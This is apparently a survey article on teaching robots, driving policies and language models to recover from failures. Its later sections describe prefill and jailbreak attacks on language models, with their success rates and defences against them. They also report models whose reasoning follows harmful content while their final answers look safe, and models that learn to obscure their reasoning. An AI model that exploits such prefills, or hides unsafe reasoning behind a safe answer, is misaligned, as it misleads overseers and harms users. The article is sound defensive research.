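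*RAP* applies the drawing approach to cars that steer from camera images. It redraws recorded scenes as simple shapes from the driver's viewpoint, on the grounds that driving depends more on geometry than on texture or lighting. It then trains the network to represent real and drawn images similarly. The resulting system ranked first on four driving benchmarks. These rankings are weak evidence about recovery, because only about 8,500 of the roughly 565,000 training examples showed a disturbed path, and most of the extra data served other purposes.

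### Ways back for a robot arm

The same approach works for a robot arm with a camera on its wrist, because moving the gripper changes the camera's view much as moving a car does. *Diffusion Meets DAgger* (2024) uses an image-generating model to draw what the camera would see from slightly off the recorded path, and computes the action from the size and direction of the displacement. *D-CODA* (2025) does this for two-armed robots, generating a new view for each wrist camera.

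An action label that points to the next recorded position can send the gripper backwards. This happens if, for example, the generated view is from two centimetres ahead of the gripper's recorded position, but the next recorded position is only one centimetre ahead. *Diffusion Meets DAgger* therefore compares several ways of choosing the displacements and labels so that the actions lead towards the goal.

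Software can also generate a whole recovery motion. Ma, Auddy and Toussaint, in *Velocity Field Based Data Augmentation for Corrective Imitation Learning*, start with paths that a planning program has produced in a simulator. They place the arm somewhere off a path and set its velocity to

velocity = −α∇d + ḟ.

Here d is the distance to the path, so −∇d points straight back to it, and α sets how strongly the arm is pulled in that direction. The second term, ḟ, is the velocity along the path. If the arm is four centimetres away, returns at two centimetres a second and moves along the path at three, it rejoins the path after two seconds, six centimetres further on. The simulator carries out the motion and records new observations, so the images have no editing artefacts.

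Ma and colleagues tested this on a cube-lifting task in which they moved the cube partway through each attempt. They compared 200 planned demonstrations, the same 200 with 500 recovery motions added, and 700 planned demonstrations from random starting positions. They trained a simple neural network and a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually refining random noise.

| Policy and time of the move | 200 planned | 200 planned, 500 recoveries | 700 random starts |
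|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, step 30 | 15% | 60% | 60% |
| Simple network, step 70 | 0% | 35% | 30% |
| Diffusion policy, step 30 | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Diffusion policy, step 70 | 30% | 60% | 90% |

The recovery motions helped, but they also more than tripled the amount of data. With the same number of demonstrations, random starting positions did about as well in three of the four comparisons and much better in the other. This may be because a recovery motion returns the arm to an old path, whereas a new plan takes it to the cube from wherever it is. If a planner is available, using it to generate more plans may be simpler and at least as good. The experiment covers only one easy task, and Ma and colleagues leave tasks with more complicated contact for later work.

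### Generating the failure and its correction

These edits change the position of a car or gripper, but not what happens to the objects around it. Dream2Fix, a system described in *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), is meant to generate those effects too. It uses a world model, which predicts a video of what would happen if a robot performed a given series of actions.

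The software takes a successful demonstration by a real robot and alters the actions around when the gripper opens or closes. It can make the gripper close too late, too weakly, or not at all, or shift it sideways. The world model generates a video of the result. The software can compute the correction by reversing its own change. If it moved the gripper two steps to the right, the label is a move of two steps to the left.

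Automatic checks then removed videos that showed no failure, contained obvious visual errors or implied impossible robot movements. The checks rejected 41.9 percent, leaving more than 120,000 pairs of failures and corrections. Li, Lei and colleagues used these pairs to train a vision-language model that analyzes a failed attempt and proposes a correction in words that software can convert into robot commands.

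The trained model's corrections scored 81.3 percent on generated failures kept out of training, using a measure that gives partial credit. The best general-purpose model scored 19.7 percent. Part of this gap probably reflects familiarity with the format, since a model can hardly infer how far one "step" is without training on these labels. On recordings from a real robot, the trained model scored 47.2 percent and the best general-purpose model scored 37.4 percent.

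The team also tested the trained model's corrections on a real robot, with 50 runs in each setting. They succeeded in 46 percent of runs when the failures came from the team's own collection, and in 40 percent when they came from a separate robot policy. Corrections from Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, succeeded in 36 and 30 percent, respectively. Both differences amount to five runs, so they could be due to chance. Still, the trained model learned only from generated failures, and some of what it learned evidently carried over to real ones.

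Reversing a change does not always undo its effects. If a gripper closes late and knocks over a cup, closing earlier would reverse the change, but the cup is already on its side. In Dream2Fix, the robot replays the edited movement after the correction, which is closer to making a better second attempt than to recovering from the first. Li, Lei and colleagues chose the four types of failure because current world models can produce them reliably. A robot trained on them may still lack examples of the failures that are hardest to generate, such as spills, tangled cables or jammed parts.

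Another approach is to reuse real failures. *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) takes the robot's movement from a recorded failure and inserts it into a recording of a success. A world model then generates a video of that movement in the new scene. The movement can have a different effect there, or none, so AI models and human reviewers label each video by what it shows. In a factory task of moving reels of components, 108 such insertions produced 75 usable failures, six of which were not the kind intended.

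With these videos added to the real training data, a failure detector found 33 of 36 real failures, up from 28, and raised false alarms in none of 41 successful runs, down from five. But a detector only has to flag that something has gone wrong. Software can't produce a correction by reversing the inserted movement, so a person or another program would have to work out the response before such videos could be used to teach recovery.

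### When other people would have reacted

Edited driving data has a similar problem with other road users. If a car swerves towards another, the second car may brake or move away, but in an edited recording it carries on as before. Goff and colleagues list this among the limits of altered camera images. The software also has to estimate what was hidden behind other objects, and headlights and reflections look wrong from the new position, especially at night. These errors grow with distance from the original camera position, so Goff and colleagues usually keep the shift below four metres. That covers drifting within a lane but is a short distance along a road, so late braking is harder to depict than poor steering.

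The rule that computes the response can also ignore things a driver would consider. ALVINN's rule accounted for where the driver was heading but not for whether a cyclist was in the way. Even for simple drifting, computed corrections may lack something that real ones contain. Codevilla and colleagues' policy already had images from side-facing cameras but still benefited greatly from steering noise. The noisy recordings showed a person responding as the car moved, including the delay before each correction took effect.

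When *SimScale* moves the car off its recorded path, it uses a standard model of how drivers follow one another to make the surrounding vehicles respond. This is more realistic than traffic that ignores the car, but it adds another rule, and the training data can be no better than that rule's accuracy in describing how people drive. Bansal and colleagues expected highly interactive situations, such as merging, to require a simulation in which the learner could try things out and other drivers would respond.

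## Staging hazards in simulators and generated worlds

A simulator computes the result of whatever the learner does, including how objects and other drivers respond, without endangering anyone or leaving a mess to clean up.

A simulator can save the whole state of a scene, including how fast everything is moving. It can therefore restore even the moment when a cup is slipping out of a gripper, and a learner can practise from there as often as needed.

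Engineers can write a hazard themselves, for instance by parking a broken-down lorry across a lane. Software can also search for one by trying different paths for another car until one leads to a collision. This can find hazards that nobody thought of, but some may hardly ever occur. A team can also let a trained policy run until it fails and save the state in which it failed. Using these saved failures addresses Hu and colleagues' objection that people stage the wrong problems.

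The recovery may come from a person at the controls, from the learner's own trial and error, or from a planner that knows the exact position and speed of everything in the scene. The learner will have only its cameras, so a planner can demonstrate recoveries that the learner cannot imitate, such as braking for a cyclist hidden behind a van.

### Failures saved from six policies

*LIBERO-RECOVER* takes its failures from six trained policies that ran undisturbed on 130 simulated tasks. A vision-language model marked the point in each video where the run began to go wrong, and the software retrieved the simulator's state from that point. Four people then recorded 3,184 recoveries from 413 saved failures, or nearly eight for each. The recordings total about 8.7 hours.

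The team graded failures on four levels by what the robot must do to recover. At the easiest level, it only has to repeat the action. At the second, it has to change its approach, for instance by grasping from another side. At the third, it has to put an object right before continuing, and at the hardest, it has to clear away something else that is blocking the task. On the largest group of tasks, the best scores at the four levels were 39.4, 20.6, 17.6 and 0 percent, and none of the six policies ever cleared an obstruction.

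The team then trained two of the policies on a mix of ordinary demonstrations and human recoveries, with recoveries making up about 40 percent of the frames. It kept the failures used for training out of the final test.

| Policy | Recovery, before | Recovery, after | Normal start, before | Normal start, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 17.8% | 21.2% | 86.5% | 87.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 20.8% | 25.4% | 97.1% | 96.6% |

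These figures can't support the team's conclusion that practice on restored failures does little for the failures a policy meets during an ordinary run. OpenVLA-OFT failed in only 2.9 percent of its ordinary runs. If training had rescued another 4.6 percent of those failures, overall success would have risen by about 0.13 percentage points, far too little for a test of this size to detect. For GR00T N1.5, the same calculation predicts a gain of about 0.5 points, and the measured gain was 0.7.

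The small improvement in recovery itself is more discouraging, especially as some of it may come from the extra training rather than the recoveries. Training covered only about half an epoch, which may explain the small gain, since the policies may never have seen many of the recovery frames. At least ordinary performance barely changed, whereas it fell sharply in FailPoint-X.

Even after this training, a policy reached for a toppled coffee pot as if it were still upright. Recovery also became less likely as the number of actions between observations rose from 4 to 32. Action chunking can stop small errors from compounding, but by spacing out observations it delays the moment when a robot can detect that its gripper is empty.

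### Recovery skills from a digital twin

Recording thousands of recoveries takes a lot of human work even when nothing can break. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives much of this work to a coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and revises programs.

The agent first builds a digital twin, a simulated copy of a particular robot workstation. It adjusts the positions of objects and how they behave on contact until a recorded movement, replayed in the twin, matches the real camera footage. Then it attempts the task in the twin. When an attempt fails, the agent names the recovery needed, such as pushing down a ring that has caught on the tip of a peg, and writes and tests a program to perform it.

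Successful recoveries in the twin become training data for a recovery policy, which is separate from the policy that does the task. This should protect ordinary performance, because the task policy never trains on the recoveries.

On the real robot, a vision-language model monitors the task policy and calls the recovery policy when something goes wrong. The model then checks whether the scene is ready for another attempt. If the robot has no suitable recovery or the recovery fails, a person demonstrates one. Both policies then train on the new data, including the robot's own successes.

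Liu and colleagues tested the system on two-armed robots that packed a pencil box, stacked rings on a peg, and drew and discarded mahjong tiles. They ran 20 trials per task in each setting. The initial task policy succeeded in 23.8 percent of trials. That rose to 77.5 percent after further training on real runs and human demonstrations, and to 87.5 percent with the recovery policy also switched on.

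The final gain, 70 successes out of 80 instead of 62, could be due to chance, although all four tasks improved. It also doesn't measure what the twin contributed, because the recovery policy had learned from people as well. To find that out, someone would have to test a recovery policy trained only in the twin.

The need for human help fell as training went on. People took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round of collecting data on drawing a tile, and in none of seven in the fourth. In a later session, one operator supervised four robots and controlled them for 11 percent of their combined time.

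The team also tried the system on two simulated benchmarks, where it averaged 78.8 and 64.9 percent, compared with 71.7 and 38.0 percent for the best earlier systems. In these tests, one of the agent's programs took over when the policy had stalled or used up its time, and the program could finish the task itself. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having a second system and more time, which is a real benefit but does not mean the original policy learned anything.

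### Correcting a policy inside a learned world

A digital twin requires a model of every object, and these are hard to build for things that bend and fold. A world model doesn't need them because it learns from recordings. *Hi-WM* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to collect takeovers without a real robot.

The policy acts inside the world model while a person watches the predicted video. When the run starts to go wrong, the person takes over for a few corrective actions. The software stores earlier states, so the person can go back and correct the same failure in several ways. With a real robot, each correction would require rebuilding the scene. The corrections then become part of the policy's training data.

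The team tested the method on three real tasks with rigid and soft objects, using two kinds of policy. Success on the real robot rose by an average of 37.9 percentage points over the original policies, and was 19.0 points higher than with a comparison method that also ran the policy inside the world model. The 19-point difference is the better estimate of what the human corrections added, because both methods used the world model.

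Success in the world model also correlated strongly with success in reality (r = 0.953). This makes the world model useful for comparing policies, but it may still overstate their success rates, since the correlation would be perfect even if every policy scored exactly 30 points too high. The gains on real robots are better evidence that the corrections carried over.

Like cloned policies, world models can lack experience of failure. One trained mostly on successes might show a gripper lifting a cup that it actually missed, so a person watching would see nothing to correct. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) addresses this by training a world model further on altered actions. The training rewards predictions that follow the action and look physically plausible, so it doesn't need video of the real outcome. But a plausible prediction can still be wrong. If the model shows a cup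 falling to the left when a real one would have fallen to the right, a person who corrects that fall is teaching the robot to reach for the wrong place.

People can also help after the simulated training. In *HIER*, one copy of the policy generates runs in a world model, and a second copy trains on those runs and then acts with occasional human help.

### Building collisions out of ordinary driving

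Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) ran the most direct recent test of simulated driving hazards in *CriticalScenes*. They turned 53 ordinary recorded scenes into three-dimensional reconstructions in which software could move the cars. The software picked a point 5 to 15 seconds ahead on the recorded route and searched for a path that would bring another car there at the same moment, so that the learner would crash if it drove as the human had.

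A planner then computed how to avoid the crash, either by braking or by swerving and rejoining the route. The team rejected scenes with impossible movements or badly distorted images, kept 188, and used 100 of those for training. Each accepted scene took about 20 minutes to process, including its share of the reconstruction work.

The team trained two driving networks on these hazards mixed with 100 ordinary scenes. It tested them in NeuroNCAP, a separate simulator that puts a car on a collision course with the one the network is driving. Each version drove 2,000 times.

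| Collision rate | SparseDrive, before | SparseDrive, after | UniAD, before | UniAD, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hazards | 52.7% | 28.2% | 66.7% | 65.2% |
| Head-on | 69.0% | 50.6% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Stationary car | 56.3% | 19.7% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| From the side | 32.8% | 14.4% | 76.8% | 78.4% |

SparseDrive avoided nearly half of its previous collisions, while UniAD hardly improved. Theocharous and colleagues suspect the difference comes from how the networks choose a path. SparseDrive picks from a set of typical paths, to which the team had added evasive ones. But adding these paths without the training raised the collision rate to 57.0 percent.

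UniAD had seemed to learn very well. On 20 hazards kept out of training, the average distance between its planned position three seconds ahead and the planner's fell from 16.8 metres before training to 2.0 metres after. SparseDrive's plans moved slightly further from the planner's, yet it became the much safer driver. As in Goff and colleagues' tests, better prediction did not mean better driving, so testing simulated hazards requires letting the network drive.

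SparseDrive's 28.2 percent result probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat. SparseDrive drove best after two passes through the training data and then got worse, and the team reported the two-pass version. If they chose that version by its NeuroNCAP score, the 28.2 percent is partly due to picking the best score. Training also worsened SparseDrive's planning on ordinary recordings, where its planned position after three seconds went from 0.95 to 1.62 metres away from the human driver's.

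*SimScale* covers a wider range of hazards, including drifting out of lane as well as near-collisions, and compares two sources of recovery examples. For one, software searches a library of human driving for a path that leads back to the recorded route. For the other, a planner with full knowledge of the scene produces the path. The human paths had an advantage only when there were few simulated examples. As the data grew, the planner's examples became more useful, probably because they did not always lead back to the same recorded route.

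Adding simulated data raised the scores of four versions of three driving networks by 5 to 9 points out of 100 on a test of difficult scenes, and by at most 2.9 points on 12,146 recorded scenes. The recorded scenes are a stricter check on whether the training helps outside the simulator, because the test of difficult scenes includes some reconstructed with the same technique as the training data.

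### Generated rare events at Waymo

A test needs only a hazard and a way to judge the outcome, while training also needs an example of the right response or a score for the learner to improve. Scenes used for training make poor tests, because the learner may have learned only how to handle those scenes.

Companies do not always separate the two uses. In February, Waymo (2026) announced a world model that generates camera images and readings from lidar, which measures distances with lasers. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and engineers can change a scene by describing the change in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a lorry facing the wrong way and a flooded suburban street.

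Waymo describes these scenes as preparation for its driving system and as a "more rigorous safety benchmark". Gizmodo's *Waymo Catches World Model Fever* quotes a Google DeepMind post that describes them as a way to train vehicles. Waymo's announcement is evidence that the company can generate rare events, but it does not establish that they improve its cars, because it does not compare driving with and without the generated scenes.

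About ten weeks later, on April 20, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the car detected the water, slowed and kept going. The Next Web (2026) places the incident in San Antonio and reports that no one was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim measure, restricted where and when they could drive if there was a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. In May, it was still working on a permanent fix.

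Neither the announcement nor the recall report mentions whether Waymo had trained the car on simulated floods, so the incident does not show that such training fails. But the car had recognised the hazard and still responded wrongly. To correct that error, a simulation has to represent the water's depth and its effect on a moving car as well as its appearance, and the learner needs some signal for when to stop.

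### Physics, appearance and other people

The main objection to staging hazards in simulation is that simulated danger differs from real danger. Objects may slide or bounce differently, images may look wrong, and people may react in ways the simulator doesn't predict. How much these differences matter seems to depend on whether a task relies most on physics, images, or human behavior.

Transfer from simulation to reality can be excellent when the physics is simple. In Yu and colleagues' cube experiment, the policy that had seen retries succeeded in every real trial after practising only in a simulator. Transfer was much weaker in Recova. The task policy was first trained on data from a digital twin, and it succeeded in fewer than a quarter of real trials until it had also learned from real ones. Fitting a pencil tray into its box probably leaves less room for errors in simulated friction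 and contact than grasping a cube does. Liu and colleagues treat the twin as a starting point and expect the real workstation to produce failures that the twin does not.

Appearance was not a serious obstacle in *CriticalScenes*. Both networks detected the added car in more than 95 percent of unobstructed views at 5 to 35 metres. SparseDrive's improvement also carried over to a simulator with different rendering software, so the network had not just learned the quirks of one set of images. But both simulators start from the same recordings, which makes this a less demanding test than a new city or camera. In *SimScale*, however, adding more examples based on human paths sometimes made driving worse, which the team attributes to accumulated visual flaws.

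*SimScale* also measured how much the reactions of other drivers matter. Two versions of one network scored 44.4 and 46.7 when trained with traffic that responded to the car, compared with 43.7 and 45.6 when the traffic ignored it. The responsive traffic produced higher scores despite providing fewer examples, 120,000 against 141,000. The difference is small, but the simulated drivers followed a simple rule for keeping their distance, so the comparison can't show what would happen with drivers who hesitate, wave someone through or panic.

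Several of these methods have improved robots' success in the real world. The driving results are weaker evidence, because neither *CriticalScenes* nor *SimScale* tested its networks in a real car. These results show that training on one set of simulated hazards can help with other simulated hazards and with recorded traffic, but much of the benefit could disappear on the road.

### Learning to recover without a demonstrator

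If a simulator can restore a failure thousands of times, the learner might find its own way out by reinforcement learning, without a demonstration. This already works fairly well in simulated driving. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) starts from a collision and works backwards to the movements that would cause it. A policy then practises on these scenes by reinforcement learning. On difficult scenes from recorded traffic, it collided less often than policies that had practised on hazards from three other generators, and it drove no worse on ordinary scenes.

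The hazards can also come from real logs. Theocharous and colleagues describe World Engine, which searches driving records for events in which a policy is likely to fail, reconstructs them, and uses variations of them for reinforcement learning.

*SimScale* tested more directly whether demonstrated recoveries are necessary. One of its networks scores candidate paths, so it can learn from the simulator's scores alone. Including the planner's demonstrated recoveries in this network's simulated training data made no clear difference. The smaller version reached 46.1 points with them and 45.9 without, and the larger version reached 47.7 with them and 48.0 without.

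Ordinary human driving was still useful. When the team trained the larger version only on recorded scenes with the human paths removed, its score fell from 41.9 to 38.8. This network needed human examples of ordinary driving, but apparently not of recovering from dangerous situations.

Driving suits this approach because an escape usually takes a few seconds and software can easily tell whether the car has crashed. Recovery in a household task may require several actions in the right order, and reinforcement learning gets no reward to learn from until one attempt succeeds or the designers reward partial progress. Suppose clearing an obstruction takes three actions, and the policy tries each one 5 percent of the time when it is needed. It will succeed about once in 8,000 attempts, which a fast simulator can manage. If the task takes five actions, the success rate drops to about once in 3.2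 million attempts.

The policies in *LIBERO-RECOVER* that never cleared an obstruction would probably face this problem. Rewarding the robot for reaching any state from which it already knows how to finish can shorten the search. Liu and colleagues cite RecoveryChaining, a method that learns to return to such states and has transferred from simulation to the real world. But the robot still has to reach such a state once by itself.

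A few human recoveries can provide that first success. The demonstrated retries in the cube experiment probably did so, but they helped only after practice in the simulator. Reinforcement learning can therefore greatly reduce the number of recoveries that people must record, but for tasks like this one, those few recoveries may be useful only when combined with it.

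## Red-team transcripts and bad openings for language models

Returning a robot to the state in which it failed usually takes a simulator, but a language model's state is only text, so anyone who can edit that text can return the model to the exact word where an answer began to go wrong.

For a language model, a near-miss is a conversation or answer that starts badly but could still end well. For example, the model might begin an answer by agreeing to help with a crime, then recover by changing course partway, usually to refuse or offer something harmless instead. Developers can stage this with a prefill, which is text placed at the start of the model's answer for it to continue. Attackers also use prefills where a service or open model allows them, so these near-misses occur outside training too.

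### From transcript to training example

A red-team transcript is a record of a conversation or task in which someone tried to make a model misbehave. Turning one into training data takes four steps:

1. A red-teamer gets the model to give a bad answer. The red-teamer may be another model or a person, for whom the work can be distressing.
2. A person or a classifier judges whether the answer is harmful and, ideally, where the harm begins.
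3. A person or a model writes a better continuation, or selects one from several candidates.
4. The model trains on the result.

Checking answers for safety can eliminate most of the material. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) started from a public dataset in which people had marked the better of two answers to each prompt. Some of the preferred answers were unsafe, and many of the prompts had nothing to do with safety. The team kept only pairs in which a classifier rated the preferred answer safe and the other unsafe, which removed about 90 percent of the data and left 1,367 pairs.

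What the model learns depends on where the better continuation begins. If it replaces the whole answer, the near-miss in the transcript is lost, and the example shows a harmful request followed by an immediate refusal. This teaches avoidance, because the model never sees an answer recover from a bad opening, just as ALVINN never saw the road from off-centre.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that the safety training of that time mostly taught models how to begin their answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an early open model from Meta, opened 96.1 percent of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers supplied the first words of a harmful answer for the model to continue, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than half. A version of the model without safety training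 gave harmful answers 68.6 percent of the time, but only 2.1 percent when its answers had to start with an apologetic refusal.

Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of starting a harmful answer and a 60 percent chance of finishing one it has started. In ordinary testing, it will give harmful answers to about six in 10,000 requests. An attacker who supplies the opening will succeed 60 percent of the time. Training on more immediate refusals can reduce the chance that the model starts a harmful answer without changing the chance that it finishes one.

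Qi and colleagues point out that people don't naturally write refusals that begin with harmful text. Reinforcement learning doesn't supply many examples either, because it trains the model on its own answers, and a model that has learned to refuse immediately rarely produces a bad opening to learn from.

### Safety recovery examples

Qi and colleagues therefore made the missing examples themselves. Each combines a harmful request, the first words of a harmful answer, and then a refusal, which often begins mid-sentence. The text reads strangely, and the team notes that neither human writers nor models would be likely to produce it.

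Training minimises

α × average of [−log π(r | x, h≤k)] + (1 − α) × average of [−log π(y′ | x′)].

In the first term, x is the harmful request, h≤k is the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and r is the refusal. The harmful tokens appear only as context, so the model learns to follow them with a refusal but does not learn to write them. In the second term, x′ is an ordinary instruction and y′ is the answer the model gave before this training. This term discourages the model from changing its behaviour on harmless requests.

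The team set α to 0.2, so the ordinary instructions carried four times as much weight as the safety examples. Half the time k was zero, which gives an immediate refusal, and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. The safety data contained only 256 examples.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful answers, before | Harmful answers, after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
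| Automatically optimised prompt, first test set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Automatically optimised prompt, second test set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, first test set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings, second test set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The prefill results come from a test that closely resembles the training. The other attacks were new to the model. It resisted them much better than before, but the optimised prompts still succeeded nearly one time in five. The baseline is the model before any further training, so some of the gain may come from the additional immediate refusals. On a general helpfulness test, the model's win rate against a reference model fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

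### Why later words learn less

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) attribute the weakness to the training process as well as to the examples. They argue that early words in an answer receive a stronger training signal than later ones because they influence everything after them. Safety training therefore changes the start of an answer a lot but leaves the rest closer to what the original, unaligned model would write.

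To find where training is incomplete, they looked for tokens that are more probable under the original model than under the safety-trained one. This indicator is doubtful because probabilities always add up to one, so any change that makes some tokens more likely makes others less likely, even if training has fully succeeded. Most of the tokens they found were punctuation and formatting, and there were more of them early in the answer than later, which is not what one would expect if they marked undertrained regions.

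The remedy itself worked well. It trains the model to imitate a teacher that exaggerates the effect of safety training:

teacher's score = 1.2 × safety-trained model's score − 0.2 × original model's score.

If the safety-trained model scores a token at 2 and the original model scores it at 4, the teacher scores it at 1.6, which is further from the original model's score. An extra penalty suppresses the 100 tokens that the original model scores highest relative to the safety-trained model. Across four models, the success rate of prefill attacks fell from 23.0–96.1 percent to 0.5–44.3 percent. Scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.2 points, though these tests would not detect whether a model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

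In the one direct comparison, recovery examples did almost as well as the new method. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, they reduced the success rate of prefill attacks from 23.0 to 0.8 percent, while the new method reduced it to 0.5 percent. If the weaker signal for later words is a real obstacle, a modest number of examples that start at those words seems to overcome most of it, at least in this model.

### Deleting the bad opening

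If a model refuses after writing 40 harmful tokens, those tokens are still in the answer. Zhang, Chi and colleagues trained models to write a reset marker when an answer goes wrong. The software deletes everything before the marker, so the user receives only the new answer. In the terms used for robots, the reset is the recovery, because it returns the model to the familiar position of starting an answer. The new answer is the correction.

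To make the examples, the team cut each unsafe answer at random points until a classifier rated the fragment unsafe, so that the model would learn to reset early, but only after unsafe content had appeared. In the first stage of training, the model learned to imitate the examples but got no credit for reproducing the unsafe fragment. The second stage was preference training, which compares two answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the other. In some pairs, the better answer reset after an unsafe opening. In others, the better answer was safe and did not reset, while the worse one reset after a safe opening and then became unsafe.

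The table gives the share of unsafe answers to 1,033 test prompts.

| Training | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no resets | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Imitation, with resets | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Imitation and preferences, no resets | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| Imitation and preferences, with resets | 6.1% | 1.5% |

Demonstrations of recovery did little by themselves. After imitation, the Llama model reset in only 0.2 percent of its answers to these prompts, but after preference training it reset in 49.9 percent. In the cube experiment, too, demonstrated retries became useful only after further training made them common.

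Without resets, only about 5 percent of the Llama model's answers were unsafe, so many of its resets were probably unnecessary. On these prompts, users waited an extra second on average for the first useful word, and the system produced about 12 percent less useful text in the same amount of time. Making the reset marker slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown and kept the model about as safe. On ordinary requests, the models almost never reset.

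Resets also helped against attacks that the training had not included. Prefill attacks on the Llama model succeeded 2.6 percent of the time, down from 85.0 percent. But long prompts in the style of handwritten jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) still succeeded 37.0 percent of the time. The team suggests that these prompts were too different from the training data. Attackers were also more likely to succeed with repeated attempts. When the team sampled ten answers to each prompt, at least one was unsafe for 16 percent of prompts, compared with 66 percent for the model without resets.

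Deleting a whole answer is wasteful if only one phrase in several pages is harmful. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) describes a model that can return to any point in its answer and replace only the faulty part. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) shortens the process further by having the model name the type of violation and go back a chosen distance. The 2026 paper also reports that a model trained on data made with the earlier method gave much worse answers in general conversation than a standard model. Examples of fixing mistakes can therefore damage a language model's ordinary performance, much as they damaged a robot's in FailPoint-X.

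### Starting from bad reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so a bad start can develop further before the answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the first 200 words of reasoning from a small, unsafe model and made other models continue from them. The safest DeepSeek model they tested then gave safe answers 35.1 percent of the time, down from 72.2 percent. When the small model continued from that safer model's reasoning, its share of safe answers rose from 14.0 to 51.1 percent.

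RECAP, a training method for language models, is unrelated to the robot-training method of the same name. It starts the model off with misleading reasoning, which leans towards helping when the request is harmful and towards refusing when it is harmless. The model continues from there, and reinforcement learning rewards it according to its final answer. Only the words the model writes itself count in training.

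Only the bad start is staged, and the model works out how to recover without a demonstration. A driving policy can do the same when a simulator repeatedly restores the moments before a crash.

Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with the same reinforcement learning on the same 5,000 prompts without prefills. The prompts included 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests of a kind that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1:

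| Test (higher is better) | Original | Without prefills | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, direct harmful requests | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| Safe answers, same requests with bad reasoning prefilled | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe answers, WildJailbreak | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Helpfulness on harmless requests, XSTest | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |
| Mathematics, MATH-500 | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% |

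The most important gain is on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests. This test used no prefills, so the benefit extended beyond the kind of near-miss the team had staged. Three other types of jailbreak also succeeded less often, although about 12 to 21 percent of those attempts still worked.

Safety first rose and then fell as the share of harmful requests with a bad start increased, and the team chose half as the best trade-off between safety and helpfulness. When every harmful request had a bad start, the model was less safe than at intermediate shares because it was no longer trained to start its own reasoning safely. FailPoint-X's robot policy may have had the same problem after training only on takeovers that began partway through a task. Longer prefills generally helped up to 500 words, but at 700 the model seemed to rely on them too much.

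The opening also had to be bad. Prefilling safe reasoning produced a less safe model than using no prefills, because the difficult part was already done and the model could earn its reward by continuing from there.

### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

RECAP rewards only the final answer, so the model can follow the bad reasoning for a long time and still earn full reward if it refuses at the end. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, trained another model with RECAP and found that this often happened. With bad reasoning prefilled, the model gave a safe final answer 99.4 percent of the time, but it recognised the harm and turned away from it in its reasoning only 57.8 percent of the time.

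Zhou and colleagues call this mismatch deceptive, but it can occur without any intent to deceive, since a model that reasons badly and then refuses may have recovered late. Late recovery is still a problem if users can read harmful details in the reasoning.

Their alternative, SARA, also rewards early recognition:

reward = ½ × (safety of reasoning) × (1 − k/N) + ½ × (safety of answer).

N is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the number that come before the first one in which the model recognises the harm and turns away. Suppose the reasoning has 20 sentences and scores 0.9 for safety, and the answer scores 1. The reward is 0.86 if four sentences come before the turn and 0.59 if 16 do.

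With SARA, the model recognised the harm and turned away from it in 75.1 percent of its reasoning, while the share of safe answers fell to 97.4 percent. Training on the reasoning also risks making it look safer without being safer. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which models under this kind of pressure learned to obscure their reasoning.

### Reflection during pretraining

All of these methods add recovery after a model has learned to write from ordinary text. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) started earlier, during pretraining. They divided each document into segments of up to about 100 words, used a small classifier to insert a verdict of "Safe" or "Unsafe" after each one, and ended the text after an unsafe verdict. A model trained on these documents learns to check its writing at regular intervals and to stop if a segment is unsafe.

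The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, then gave them ordinary instruction training. The team could add the verdicts at either stage.

| Where the verdicts appeared | Harmful answers after a prefill | Harmful answers to optimised prompts (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Instruction training only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
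| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from adding verdicts to the instruction training, and adding them to pretraining as well cut the remaining failures by more than half. Adding verdicts only to pretraining did not help, presumably because the later training taught the model to answer without them.

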